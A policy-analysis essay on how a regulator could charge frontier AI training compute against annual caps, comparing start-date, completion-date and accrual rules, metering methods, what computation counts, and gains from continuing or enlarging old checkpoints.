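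The date of first internal use fits best if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because that is when the model begins to help. Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin deploying a new frontier model internally, so a law based on his proposal would have to define this date anyway. But internal use can begin in stages. Engineers may try out checkpoints while training continues, then a team adopts one, then the whole company does. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic pushed back the "full" internal deployment of one frontier model, so a partial deployment may have come first.

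Release would be the worst of the four dates for a cap, although it is the easiest to check and the AI Act already defines it. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity, whether for payment or free, including through an online interface. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If the regulator charged runs at release, a pause like that would postpone the charge, and a model that a company never released would use none of its allowance. Developers that kept their strongest models for their own research would gain the most.

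A drafter could define the end of a run as the earliest of several events: the developer's declaration that the run is over, the first internal use for anything except testing, release, and a fixed number of days after the start. The developer could then delay the charge only by not using or releasing the model, and only until the fixed number of days had passed.

### Training that never stops

The fixed number of days matters most for continuous training, which has no natural end. Erben and colleagues also describe large post-training programmes on existing models, where a company can skip the design stage and many of the scaling experiments, so one phase closely follows another. A regulator using a completion-date rule with no time limit might never charge any of this compute.

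Suppose, then, that the regulator closes every run after D days at most, charges the compute used so far and treats whatever comes next as a new run. At New Year, any uncharged compute must come from runs that started within the last D days. If the developer's chips perform r FLOP a day in total, its use in year 1 can't exceed

A + r × D.

For the example developer, r is about 6.6×10^24 FLOP a day.

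| Longest time before the regulator closes a run | Most compute uncharged at New Year (×10^27 FLOP) | Highest year 1 use, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 182 days | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 30 days | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 14 days | 0.09 | 1.1 |

A limit of 182 days would still allow more than twice the cap, and a developer with more chips could borrow proportionally more. A limit of 30 days works fairly well, but it splits almost every large run into pieces. Shortening the limit moves the completion-date rule toward charging compute as the developer uses it, and at 30 days the regulator is more or less doing that.

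### Two rules that run from a late date

EU law already has a transitional rule that depends on whether a model had been released by a certain day. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers that had placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the AI Act. Models released later get no such period, though the Commission could not impose fines before August 2026. The date of training makes no difference. A model that was fully trained but unreleased on 2 August 2025 is treated the same as one that was halfway through training or only planned. Two identical models, released on 1 August and 3 August 2025, would have compliance dates two years apart.

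This is reasonable for a transition, since nobody can credibly claim that an unreleased model was already on sale. But the extra time covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, including any further training by the same provider. A company that released a model in July 2025 and trained it much further in 2026 therefore appears to keep the 2027 date for the whole model. An equivalent rule under a cap would fix a model's charge at its first release and let the developer add compute afterwards without further charge.

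The other rule is still mostly a proposal. Amodei wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better ones). A qualified agency could lengthen it, and Diario TI notes an exception for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

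The essay says when the 14-day period in Anthropic's trial starts, but not when the proposed 60 to 90 days would start. The trial covers the 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier", which Mynavi News reports as 14 days from the completion of training. Olle Häggström reproduces both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) treats the longer wait as beginning after training too. That is the natural reading, but a statute would have to state it and define "after training".

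With its original dates and the same one-fifth for post-training, the example run finishes pretraining on 23 February and reinforcement learning on 31 March. A 14-day wait counted from the end of pretraining would expire on 9 March, three weeks before the model was finished. Counted from the end of reinforcement learning, it would expire on 14 April. A 60-day wait would expire on 24 April or 30 May, respectively.

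Frequent updates cause trouble here too. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, but he assumes, generously by his own account, that from January 2027 the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both estimates rely on modelling from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If the law covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could make a series of small updates, none of them significant alone, and wait less than in either estimate.

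elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define a lag by a model's age, so that a company may use only models at least a certain number of months old for AI research. This still requires a date of birth. They mention an alternative that doesn't, which is to allow any model no more capable than the ones the company trained that many months ago.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most precise answer. Before using a checkpoint internally, the developer would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. For a set number of days afterward, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. It could keep training the same weights during that time, because a ban on further training would give developers a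 reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so enough small updates would eventually trigger it.

A cap could use the same filing. The regulator would charge the compute used to produce a checkpoint on the day the developer filed the checkpoint's hash. This would not solve the 1 + g problem, because a developer could still do 99% of next year's run in December. But nobody could use the checkpoint, except for testing, until it was filed.

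Using one date for both the charge and the waiting period also has an advantage. A developer wants training to end early if a waiting period follows, but often wants it to end late if a charge follows. Moving the end from 28 December to 2 January would delay the end of the waiting period by only five days, which few companies would mind. Leaving a nearly finished model alone for a year, to charge it to a larger allowance, would delay it by a year.

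### Start and completion dates for battleships

Negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty also had to deal with slow, expensive projects. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Its replacement tables list the ships to be laid down, or begun, each year and the ships to be completed. In the American table, the first two replacements are laid down in 1931 and completed in 1934, and older ships are scrapped as the new ones enter service.

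The general rules also use both dates. A navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and lay the new keel three years before that. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship before 12 November 1931. The navy normally had to begin disabling the old ship by the day its successor was complete. If the successor was late, the work had to begin within four years of laying the new keel. This four-year limit works like the fixed number of days for a training run, and it stopped a navy from keeping an old ship by delaying completion of the new one.

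The treaty shows how careful drafters handled the problem, but not how well the schedule worked. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to lay down no replacement battleships until after 1936, when the Washington treaty lapsed. Completion is also a better test for ships than for models. A battleship without its guns can't fight, so a navy gains little by leaving one unfinished, whereas a model that has done 95% of its training may work nearly as well as the final version.

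## Charging each period for the computation spent in it

Under an accrual rule, the first and last days of a run don't matter. The regulator charges each period for the training computation that the developer performed during it. If c(i, t) is the computation that run i used on day t, the charge to period p is

q(i, p) = Σ c(i, t), added up over every day t in p.

For the example run, the sum is 0.6×10^27 FLOP in each year, which leaves 0.4×10^27 of the year 1 allowance and 1.4×10^27 of the year 2 allowance.

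Under the start-date and completion-date rules, moving one date across New Year can move all 1.2×10^27 FLOP from one period to the other. Under accrual, starting the example run a day later moves only about 6.6×10^24 FLOP, half a percent of the run, and the developer does that work a day later. Holding back the last hour of a run gains nothing, because only that hour's computation remains to be charged. Physical use equals charged use, so it can't exceed the cap, whatever the growth factor from one period to the next. The regulator also doesn't have to decide when a continuously trained model began, since the daily totals are the same either way.

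The cap still applies to each calendar year, not to every twelve-month span. A developer with about 980,000 H100s could therefore use its year 1 allowance in November and December and its year 2 allowance in January and February, performing 3.0×10^27 FLOP in four months. Shorter periods would limit this, and accrual makes them practical because runs that cross a boundary cause no special difficulty.

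In exchange, the regulator gives up the early decision that a start-date rule provides. Nobody approves a run's total, so a developer may begin a run that its later allowances won't cover. Suppose the government cuts the year 2 allowance to 0.4×10^27 in December. The example run would reach the limit at the beginning of March with a sixth of its computation left, and would have to wait ten months. The developer would at least have a legal, mostly trained model, whereas under the completion-date rule it could not lawfully finish the run that year.

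### Metering the chips

The European Commission's guidelines already contain the arithmetic for an accrual charge. Their hardware-based formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each stretch with a constant number and adds up the results. The Commission wants a single total for each model, but a cap needs only one more break, at midnight on 31 December.

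The example run's 190,000 chips, each achieving 40% of a 10^15 FLOP/s peak, perform the expected 0.6×10^27 FLOP during its 92 days in year 1.

A real run would use computation less evenly. For example, the developer might lose 40,000 chips for ten days in November, then make up the loss by raising utilisation.

| Stretch of year 1 | Chips | Utilisation | Charge (×10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–31 October | 190,000 | 40% | 0.204 |
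| 1–10 November | 150,000 | 40% | 0.052 |
| 11 November–31 December | 190,000 | 42% | 0.352 |
| Total | | | 0.607 |

The number of chips and the time are the easier figures to establish. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that cloud companies already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware, though an inspector would need more than that to check the meters. Hardware failures add little error. Erben and colleagues expect a failure about every 30 minutes with 100,000 chips, so they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered utilisation by only 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

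A chip's peak speed is higher when it stores numbers with fewer bits. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 0.99×10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1.51×10^15 for 8-bit ones as the peak speeds of Nvidia's H800 chip. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training would use up its allowance about 1.5 times as fast with the same chips at the same utilisation. Erben and colleagues report that, at equal FLOP, a model trained at higher precision performs only marginally better. That difference matters little for a threshold, but it would give a developer with spare chips and a binding cap a small incentive to go back to slower, more precise arithmetic.

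Utilisation is the least reliable figure in the formula. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60% for language models. A developer that reported 30% when the true figure was 40% would lower its year 1 charge from 0.6×10^27 to 0.45×10^27.

### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based method, which Erben and colleagues call parameter-based, doesn't use the number of chips. For each token, a forward pass (the model making its prediction) takes about two operations per parameter, and a backward pass (working out how to adjust the weights) takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly

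C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N now stands for the parameters in use and D for the number of training tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, N covers only the active parameters. The training software can log the number of tokens processed by the end of the year, which is enough to split the total. If the example run trained a model with 2 trillion active parameters, it would process about 50 trillion tokens in year 1.

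The short formula can be quite accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06×10^25. The two methods agree less well with each other. Erben and colleagues compare them on 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, and find an average gap of about 1.4 times with a standard deviation of 0.68. That spread is hard to reconcile with the claim, which they repeat from earlier work, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two.

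The example run uses 0.6×10^27 FLOP in year 1, so a 1.4-fold gap between the two methods' estimates amounts to 0.24×10^27 FLOP. This is more than the 0.2×10^27 by which the run exceeds the limit under a start-date rule. Under accrual, the run is legal by either method because even the higher estimate, 0.84×10^27, is within the allowance. But a developer whose lower estimate was above about 0.71×10^27 could comply by one method and be in breach by the other.

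Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the mean. Their main text specifies the geometric mean, but their annex specifies the harmonic mean. For 0.6 and 0.84, these are 0.71 and 0.70. The difference is small, but a law would have to specify one. Averaging also only partly reduces the effect of a low estimate. A developer that understated one of the two by 30% would still lower the geometric mean by 16%.

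The two methods are also not fully independent. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the number of tokens a computer processes each second divided by the most it could process, given the model's design and the hardware. If a developer puts this figure into the hardware formula, the chips and their speed cancel out, leaving the number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token, which is the architecture-based total. The two reports would then agree without confirming each other, so a regulator that wanted a cross-check would need utilisation figures from another source, such as activity counters on the chips.

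Whichever method the law names, developers should have to keep to it. Otherwise a company could use whichever method gave the lower estimate in a year when its allowance was tight, and the other when it had plenty. American tax regulations have a similar rule for long contracts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Look-back method* (2011) requires a contractor to keep the same method of allocating costs until the tax commissioner agrees to a change, and the new method applies only to contracts from the year of change onwards.

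### What goes into the count

Measuring a period's computation is useful only if everyone agrees which computation counts as training. The most permissive definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its brief *Measuring Training Compute* leaves out discarded versions of a model, since the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by calculating intermediate results again instead of storing them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that both exclusions would create loopholes, and propose counting all the computation a developer spends on a project.

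| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and discarded runs | Out | Out | Out if only people learned from them | In |
| Recomputation to save memory | Out | Not listed | Out | In |
| A model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Not listed | In | In | In |
| Private training data generated by a model | Not listed | Out if other models could reuse it | In, including rejected samples | In |

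All four sources mainly address thresholds for individual models. The exclusions are defensible for that purpose because a discarded branch adds nothing to the finished weights, though Casper and colleagues reject them. An allowance, however, limits a company's total training in a year, and a discarded run uses as many chips as a successful one.

Timing is another reason to count discarded runs. Suppose the developer in the example abandons its run on 15 February. Nobody knew on 31 December that this would happen, so the regulator charged 0.6×10^27 FLOP to year 1. If discarded runs were exempt, the regulator would have to refund that charge to a closed account or carry the refund into year 2. The developer could still use what it learned from the run and might still have the checkpoints. The simplest answer is to charge computation when the developer spends it, with no refunds.

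Experiments involve even larger amounts of computation. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. If the example run made up a similar share of its developer's total, the total would be between 5 and 13×10^27 FLOP, and a cap on final runs alone would miss most of it. The real total would probably be lower, because the percentages measure money rather than FLOP, and Denain and Wu note that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do on waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

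A cap that included experiments would therefore need a much larger allowance to permit the same final runs, and the regulator would have to examine almost everything a company's researchers do. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving experiments out, arguing that they advance the field in general more than any one model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, for example when basic research produces a technique that the developer later uses in a model, and they rely on itemised reports that an auditor can check. For an allowance, the approach of Casper and colleagues seems better despite the extra work, because if experiments didn't count towards it, a developer could call a large run an experiment until it succeeded.

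Restarts matter less. Repeating three hours of the example run after a hardware failure would use less than 0.1% of its total. But engineers may find that training has gone wrong and return to a checkpoint from two weeks earlier, which would discard about 0.09×10^27 FLOP, or 9% of the year 1 allowance. A token count would include this discarded work only if it covered all tokens processed, not just those on the path to the final weights. If the developer also used recomputation and repeated every forward pass in full, training would take eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the year 1 charge would rise from 0.6 to 0.8×10^27 FLOP.

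Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into inference, or running the model without updating it. Erben and colleagues count this computation when the output depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a count without inference would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The Frontier Model Forum's brief doesn't mention this kind of training, perhaps because the brief is dated May 2024, before reasoning models made such training prominent.

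Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining, but 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If the last fifth of the example run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the same 190,000 chips would need about 146 days for it instead of 37. A regulator that applied 40% throughout would charge that phase for four times the computation it used, so the developer has to meter each phase separately. Erben and colleagues explain that current tools can't divide a chip's utilisation between several programs, which makes metering harder if the same chips also serve customers. The developer would then have to use separate chips for training or accept a charge for the whole of each shared chip.

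Casper and colleagues would exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, so that a compute limit doesn't discourage it, if the developer justifies each exemption. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training can also make a model more capable. They estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on chosen examples used about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. If safety training is a similarly small share, an exemption would barely reduce the compute counted toward the limit and would mostly add to the auditor's work.

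Small omissions matter more under a cap than under a threshold. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if those techniques together make up less than 20% of a run's compute. On a run that used the whole year 1 allowance, the omissions could total almost 0.2×10^27 FLOP, twenty times the amount that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance for approximations would allow only 0.05×10^27 FLOP.

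### A limit on the year, with no limit on the model

Even perfectly accurate measurement wouldn't limit the total compute used to train a single model, because the allowance resets each year. A developer that put its whole allowance into the same model would reach 3.0×10^27 FLOP after two years. With allowances of 2.0×10^27 FLOP in each of the next three years, the total would reach 9.0×10^27 FLOP, and the developer would pass every annual check. Erben and colleagues consider an unbroken run of more than a year unlikely, but a developer could reach the same total by resuming training from checkpoints.

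To limit this, a regulator would have to measure a total that doesn't reset. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, defines a total that includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation and the training of any other models that supplied its inputs. The count goes back to the most recent point where a person made a significant change. A regulator could apply a per-model ceiling to this total and use accrual for the yearly allowance.

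### How American tax law stopped waiting for the end of a contract

Tax authorities faced the same choice with multi-year construction and manufacturing contracts. Under the completed-contract method, an American contractor reported no profit until it had finished the job. This suited contracts whose final profit was hard to predict, but it also delayed the tax. GAO's *Tax Policy* (1986), a study of these deferrals by Congress's audit office, urged Congress to disallow the method except for contractors that could show they had no reasonably dependable way to estimate their costs.

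The same year, Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which added section 460 to the Internal Revenue Code. The section generally requires the percentage-of-completion method for long contracts. Each year, the contractor divides its costs so far by the estimated total cost and reports that share of the contract's income. An earlier version of the section applied this method to only 90% of a contract and left 10% under the contractor's usual method, according to amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a site that carries federal trade law. The current section covers the whole contract but exempts home building and some smaller contractors.

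In a hypothetical example, a builder signs a two-year contract for $100 million and expects costs of $80 million. The builder spends $40 million in year 1, but the job ends up costing $90 million.

| Method | Profit reported in year 1 ($ million) | Profit reported in year 2 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed contract | 0 | 10 |
| Percentage of completion, using the estimated cost | 10 | 0 |
| Percentage of completion, using the actual cost | 4.4 | 5.6 |

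The law corrects such errors with a look-back calculation. When the contract ends, the contractor works out what its tax would have been each year if it had known the actual price and costs. In this case it reported $5.6 million of profit a year too early and, at a 21% tax rate, paid about $1.2 million too soon, so the government owes it interest on that sum. If it had overestimated its costs, it would have paid too little tax in year 1 and would owe the government interest. Contractors can choose to skip the calculation when their estimated income was within 10% of the corrected figure.

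Compute is simpler to charge than profit because the regulator doesn't need an estimate of the final total. If the developer has used 0.6×10^27 FLOP by New Year, that is the charge for year 1, whether the full run takes 1.2 or 2.0×10^27. A look-back would still help correct the utilisation figure, which the developer may not have measured properly by the end of the year. If the first charge was based on a reported utilisation of 40% and a later check found 46%, the correct charge for year 1 would be 0.69×10^27, and the regulator could deduct the missing 0.09×10^27 from the year 2 allowance.

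However, a one-for-one deduction would make underreporting worthwhile. The example allowance doubles in year 2, so the deduction takes half as large a share of it as the same compute would have taken in year 1. Multiplying the debt by the allowance's growth factor would act as interest and raise the deduction to 0.18×10^27.

A later deduction can't undo training that has already taken place, whereas interest can make up for late tax. If the purpose of the cap is safety, the regulator could instead charge every run at a high assumed utilisation, say 60%, and return the difference once the developer proves a lower figure. The example run would then have a provisional charge of 0.9×10^27 in year 1, still within the allowance. Monthly corrections would return most of the difference in time for the developer to use it.

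The tax rules are a poor guide to counting failed work. Section 460 excludes independent research and unsuccessful bids from the cost of a contract, much as the Frontier Model Forum excludes experiments and discarded runs. But a contractor still records those costs elsewhere in its accounts, whereas compute excluded from a cap isn't counted anywhere. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also provides for a reversal of income when a contract ends early. This doesn't suit abandoned runs, because their compute has already been used, whereas a contractor may never receive the income from a cancelled job.

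Charging each year for its own work also left disputes over what to include. In *Tutor-Saliba Corp. v. Comm'r* (U.S. Tax Court, 2000), the tax commissioner wanted the contract price to include the expected income from claims for extra payment that the customer was still contesting, while the contractor wanted to report that income in the year it won the award.

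## What a developer gains by continuing from an old checkpoint

A yearly allowance doesn't limit the total compute used to train one model, so a developer can gain by using each year's allowance on the same model. In the hypothetical example, after two years the model has been trained with 1.5 times the year 2 allowance. The gain depends on how fast allowances grow and how much of last year's training is still useful to this year's model.

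### The total after many years

Suppose the allowance grows by a factor g each year and the developer spends all of it on the same model. If this year's allowance is A, last year's was A/g and the one before was A/g², so after n years the model's total is

K = A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/g^(n−1)).

For g above 1, the sum in brackets approaches g/(g − 1). The same sum gave the limit for a developer that saves allowances under a start-date rule, but here the developer saves nothing and stays within the cap every year.

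| Growth factor g | Total after 2 years, as a multiple of the latest allowance | After 3 years | After 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 3 |
| 1 (flat cap) | 2 | 3 | 5 | None |

If allowances quadruple every year, a developer that never starts afresh can accumulate up to a third more compute than the latest year's allowance, and most of that gain comes in the second year. Under a flat cap, the total grows by a full allowance every year. Shorter periods don't change the gain if allowances grow at the same annual rate. Quarterly allowances that double over a year grow by a factor (g) of 1.19 each quarter, and the total approaches 6.3 quarterly allowances. That is twice the allowance for the latest four quarters, the same ratio as for annual allowances that double every year.

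*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, a third more compute equals about two and a half months of growth, a doubling equals six months, and a tripling equals nine and a half. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a scaling rule under which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's test loss (its error on unseen text) by 2%, doubling the compute lowers it by about 10%, and tripling it lowers the loss by 15%.

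### How much old compute is still worth

The table assumes that old compute is as good as new. Let r be the share of the earlier total that stays useful each time training resumes, so that

useful total this year = A + r × (useful total last year).

Once the ratio of the useful total to the latest allowance has settled at some value x, last year's useful total was x × A/g. Therefore x = 1 + (r/g) × x, which gives

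x = g/(g − r), as long as r is less than g.

| Growth factor g | r = 1 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | No limit | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

Continuation and the value of r both matter most when the cap grows slowly. When the cap quadruples each year, varying r across the table's whole range changes the result by only a quarter.

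Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) contains the same derivation for developers without a cap. Barnett measures the gain by "adjusted compute", the amount a developer would need to reach the same performance from scratch. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and nothing is lost when training resumes, adjusted compute is at most 1.3 times the compute of the latest run, and he concludes that recycling old models brings only modest benefits. But if compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, at 1.3-fold a year, he puts the ratio at 4.1. (The formula gives 4.3 for exactly 1.3, so he presumably used an unrounded rate.) A government that adopts a cap wants compute growth closer to 1.3-fold than 4.2-fold a year, so Barnett's conclusion doesn't carry over to a slow-growing cap.

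Better algorithms lower r. Barnett uses an estimate, taken from computer vision, that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of each FLOP by 2.5 a year. A developer starting afresh could therefore match a year-old checkpoint with 40% of the compute used to train it. On that estimate, r is at most 0.4 for a yearly gap, even if the checkpoint loses value in no other way. Under a flat cap, a model's total FLOP could still grow without limit, but the useful total would never exceed about 1.7 times the latest allowance. If allowances double each year, the limit is 1.25 times the latest allowance.

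Continuing from old weights may also keep a developer on an old design. Barnett represents this with β, the fraction of algorithmic progress that a continued model can use. If G is the combined yearly growth of compute and algorithms, the ratio of continued to fresh training in his equations settles at β × G/(G − 1), so continuing is better than starting again only if β is above 1 − 1/G. With his 2.5-fold progress, β must be above 0.6 under a flat cap, 0.8 if allowances double each year, and 0.9 if they quadruple. Nobody seems to have measured β for frontier models.

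A developer can use the old model to teach a new one instead of keeping the old design. In kickstarting, the new model learns from the old model's outputs early in its training. In the original experiment, which used reinforcement-learning agents, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Pistillo and Villalobos cite similar work on "reincarnated" agents, in which reuse cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by 10 to 15 times but the compute needed to surpass it by only 2 to 5 times. The smaller saving is the relevant one for a developer continuing under a cap, because it wants to surpass its old model. Neither result comes from a large language model.

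### Why an old checkpoint may learn slowly

A developer chooses a model's size at the start of training, and each size suits a certain amount of compute. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chinchilla scaling law, under which compute is best used at about 20 training tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with N active parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations in total.

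By this rule, 1.0×10^27 FLOP suits a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters and 3.0×10^27 suits one with 5 trillion. If the developer trains the smaller model in year 1 and continues in year 2, the model ends with 60 tokens per parameter, three times the recommended number. The extra training still helps, and Wang and colleagues note that developers commonly train small models well past the Chinchilla optimum. But the result will be worse than a 5-trillion-parameter model trained with the same total compute. The developer could instead start with 5 trillion parameters, but then its year 1 model would have only a third of the recommended tokens and would be a poor product.

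Continuing the smaller model also takes more data, about 173 trillion tokens in total compared with 100 trillion for the larger one. If the developer trains on a different kind of text in year 2, the model may forget some of what it learned in year 1. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data into the new.

A neural network may also learn a new task more slowly after long training on an earlier one, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trace it to studies such as Ash and Adams's 2020 paper on warm starts, in which training begins from existing weights rather than random ones. They measured something similar in more than 450 training runs on language models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained each base model on general web text, then either continued training it on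 computer code or mathematics, or enlarged it and continued on the same kind of text.

Their results fit the formula

L = B × D1^(−a) × D2^(−b + c × log D1) + E,

where L is the final loss, D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, and B, a, b, c and E are positive constants. A longer first stage lowers the loss at which the second stage begins, but it also makes the exponent on D2 smaller, so each further token improves the model less. When Liew and Kato dropped this interaction (by setting c to zero), the formula's error rose by about a third for continued training on code and nearly tripled for models they had enlarged by stacking. The slowdown therefore seems stronger when the model grows.

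One comparison tested a model enlarged from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters against a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same number of new tokens. The enlarged model did better with little new training, but the from-scratch model overtook it with enough new training, even though the enlarged model had received more training in total. In the second case, r is negative because the old compute did harm.

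The experiments do not settle the question for frontier models. Liew and Kato trained their small models on at least 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla figure, but a developer with a tight allowance would more likely stay near that figure. They also say that their formula must fail at some point and that noise hid what happens in the longest runs. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) supports the general pattern, though for fine-tuning. It finds that very long pretraining can make several existing models less adaptable, and its theory predicts the most damage when the later task differs from the original one.

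### Turning a small model into a large one

Model growth addresses the problem of size by copying trained weights into a larger network, for example by duplicating layers, and then training the whole network further. Pistillo and Villalobos collect the savings that earlier papers reported compared with training the larger model from scratch.

| Method | Saving in compute | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
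| LiGO | 45% and 22% | BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium |
| Staged training | Up to 22% | Language models |
| Multi-level framework | Up to 52% | Transformer models |
| Mango | 39%, 60% and 76% | BERT-Base, GPT-Base and the image model DeiT-B |
| RaPTr | 33% | BERT-Base |

Many of the savings are between a third and a half. A developer that saves a third of the compute gets 1.5 times as much out of each new FLOP, and one that saves half gets twice as much. But these are small models by current standards, and the figures don't translate directly into r. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, growth saved about 50% of the compute, while training the small model took only 1% of the total. Taken literally, that would imply an r of 50, but this can't carry over to a checkpoint that used a whole year's allowance. Growth in that comparison mainly gave the large network a better starting point,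 which a brief run on a small network was enough to provide.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, has used growth at a much larger scale. Its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, stacking two copies to make 28 layers, and training the resulting 560-billion-parameter model on about 20 trillion tokens. By the six-operations formula, the main run took roughly 3×10^24 FLOP and the small model well under 1% of that. In Meituan's tests on smaller models, the loss rose just after stacking, then fell faster than in models with random starting weights and ended lower. The company warns that training the small model too much may make the large one use its data less efficiently. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) starts from a network with no layers or only one, and reports much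 faster large-scale training with almost all of the performance kept if the initialisation and learning-rate schedule are good.

In both cases the developer planned the growth in advance and left the small model barely trained. Under a cap, a developer would instead have put a full year's allowance into a model before wanting a bigger one. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia tested something close to this with mixture-of-experts models that they had already trained well past the Chinchilla optimum.

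They found that the placement of the copied layers matters. Stacking puts a second copy of the network on top of the first, so the last layer of the first copy feeds the first layer of the second. In a well-trained model those layers differ a lot, and further training has to correct the mismatch. Wang and colleagues instead placed each copied layer next to its original, which keeps neighbouring layers similar. The two methods performed about equally until the base model reached the Chinchilla optimum, after which placing copies next to their originals worked better. This also explains why stacking could work well for Meituan. To widen a model, they duplicated its experts and added a little random noise so that the copies would learn different things.

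In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues enlarged a 3-billion-parameter model to 6 billion parameters and trained it with another 3×10^20 FLOP. A 6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with that amount averaged 38.8% on standard tests, while models grown from an early and a late checkpoint averaged 42.1% and 49.0%. When the researchers held total compute constant, including the old training, most of the grown models did about as well as the from-scratch model or slightly better, which corresponds to an r of about 1. Models grown from the latest checkpoints did worse because little of the budget was left for training the enlarged model. The researchers advise using at least the same order of magnitude of compute for the new training as for the old.

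The paper's largest experiment grew a model from 17 to 35 and then to 70 billion parameters over a trillion tokens. The final model averaged 64.2%, against 58.0% for a model trained from scratch with the same amount of new compute. (The "10.6%" in the abstract is the relative gain, which is 6.2 percentage points.) Training the original 17-billion-parameter model further, to the same total compute, reached only about 61.2%, so enlarging it worked better. Only the smaller experiments compared a grown model with a large model trained from scratch on the same total compute. The 17-billion-parameter base took 7×10^21 FLOP, about 1/140,000 of the year 1 allowance in the hypothetical example. An r near 1 at frontier scale is therefore an extrapolation. That estimate also leaves out a year of algorithmic progress, since both stages used similar methods.

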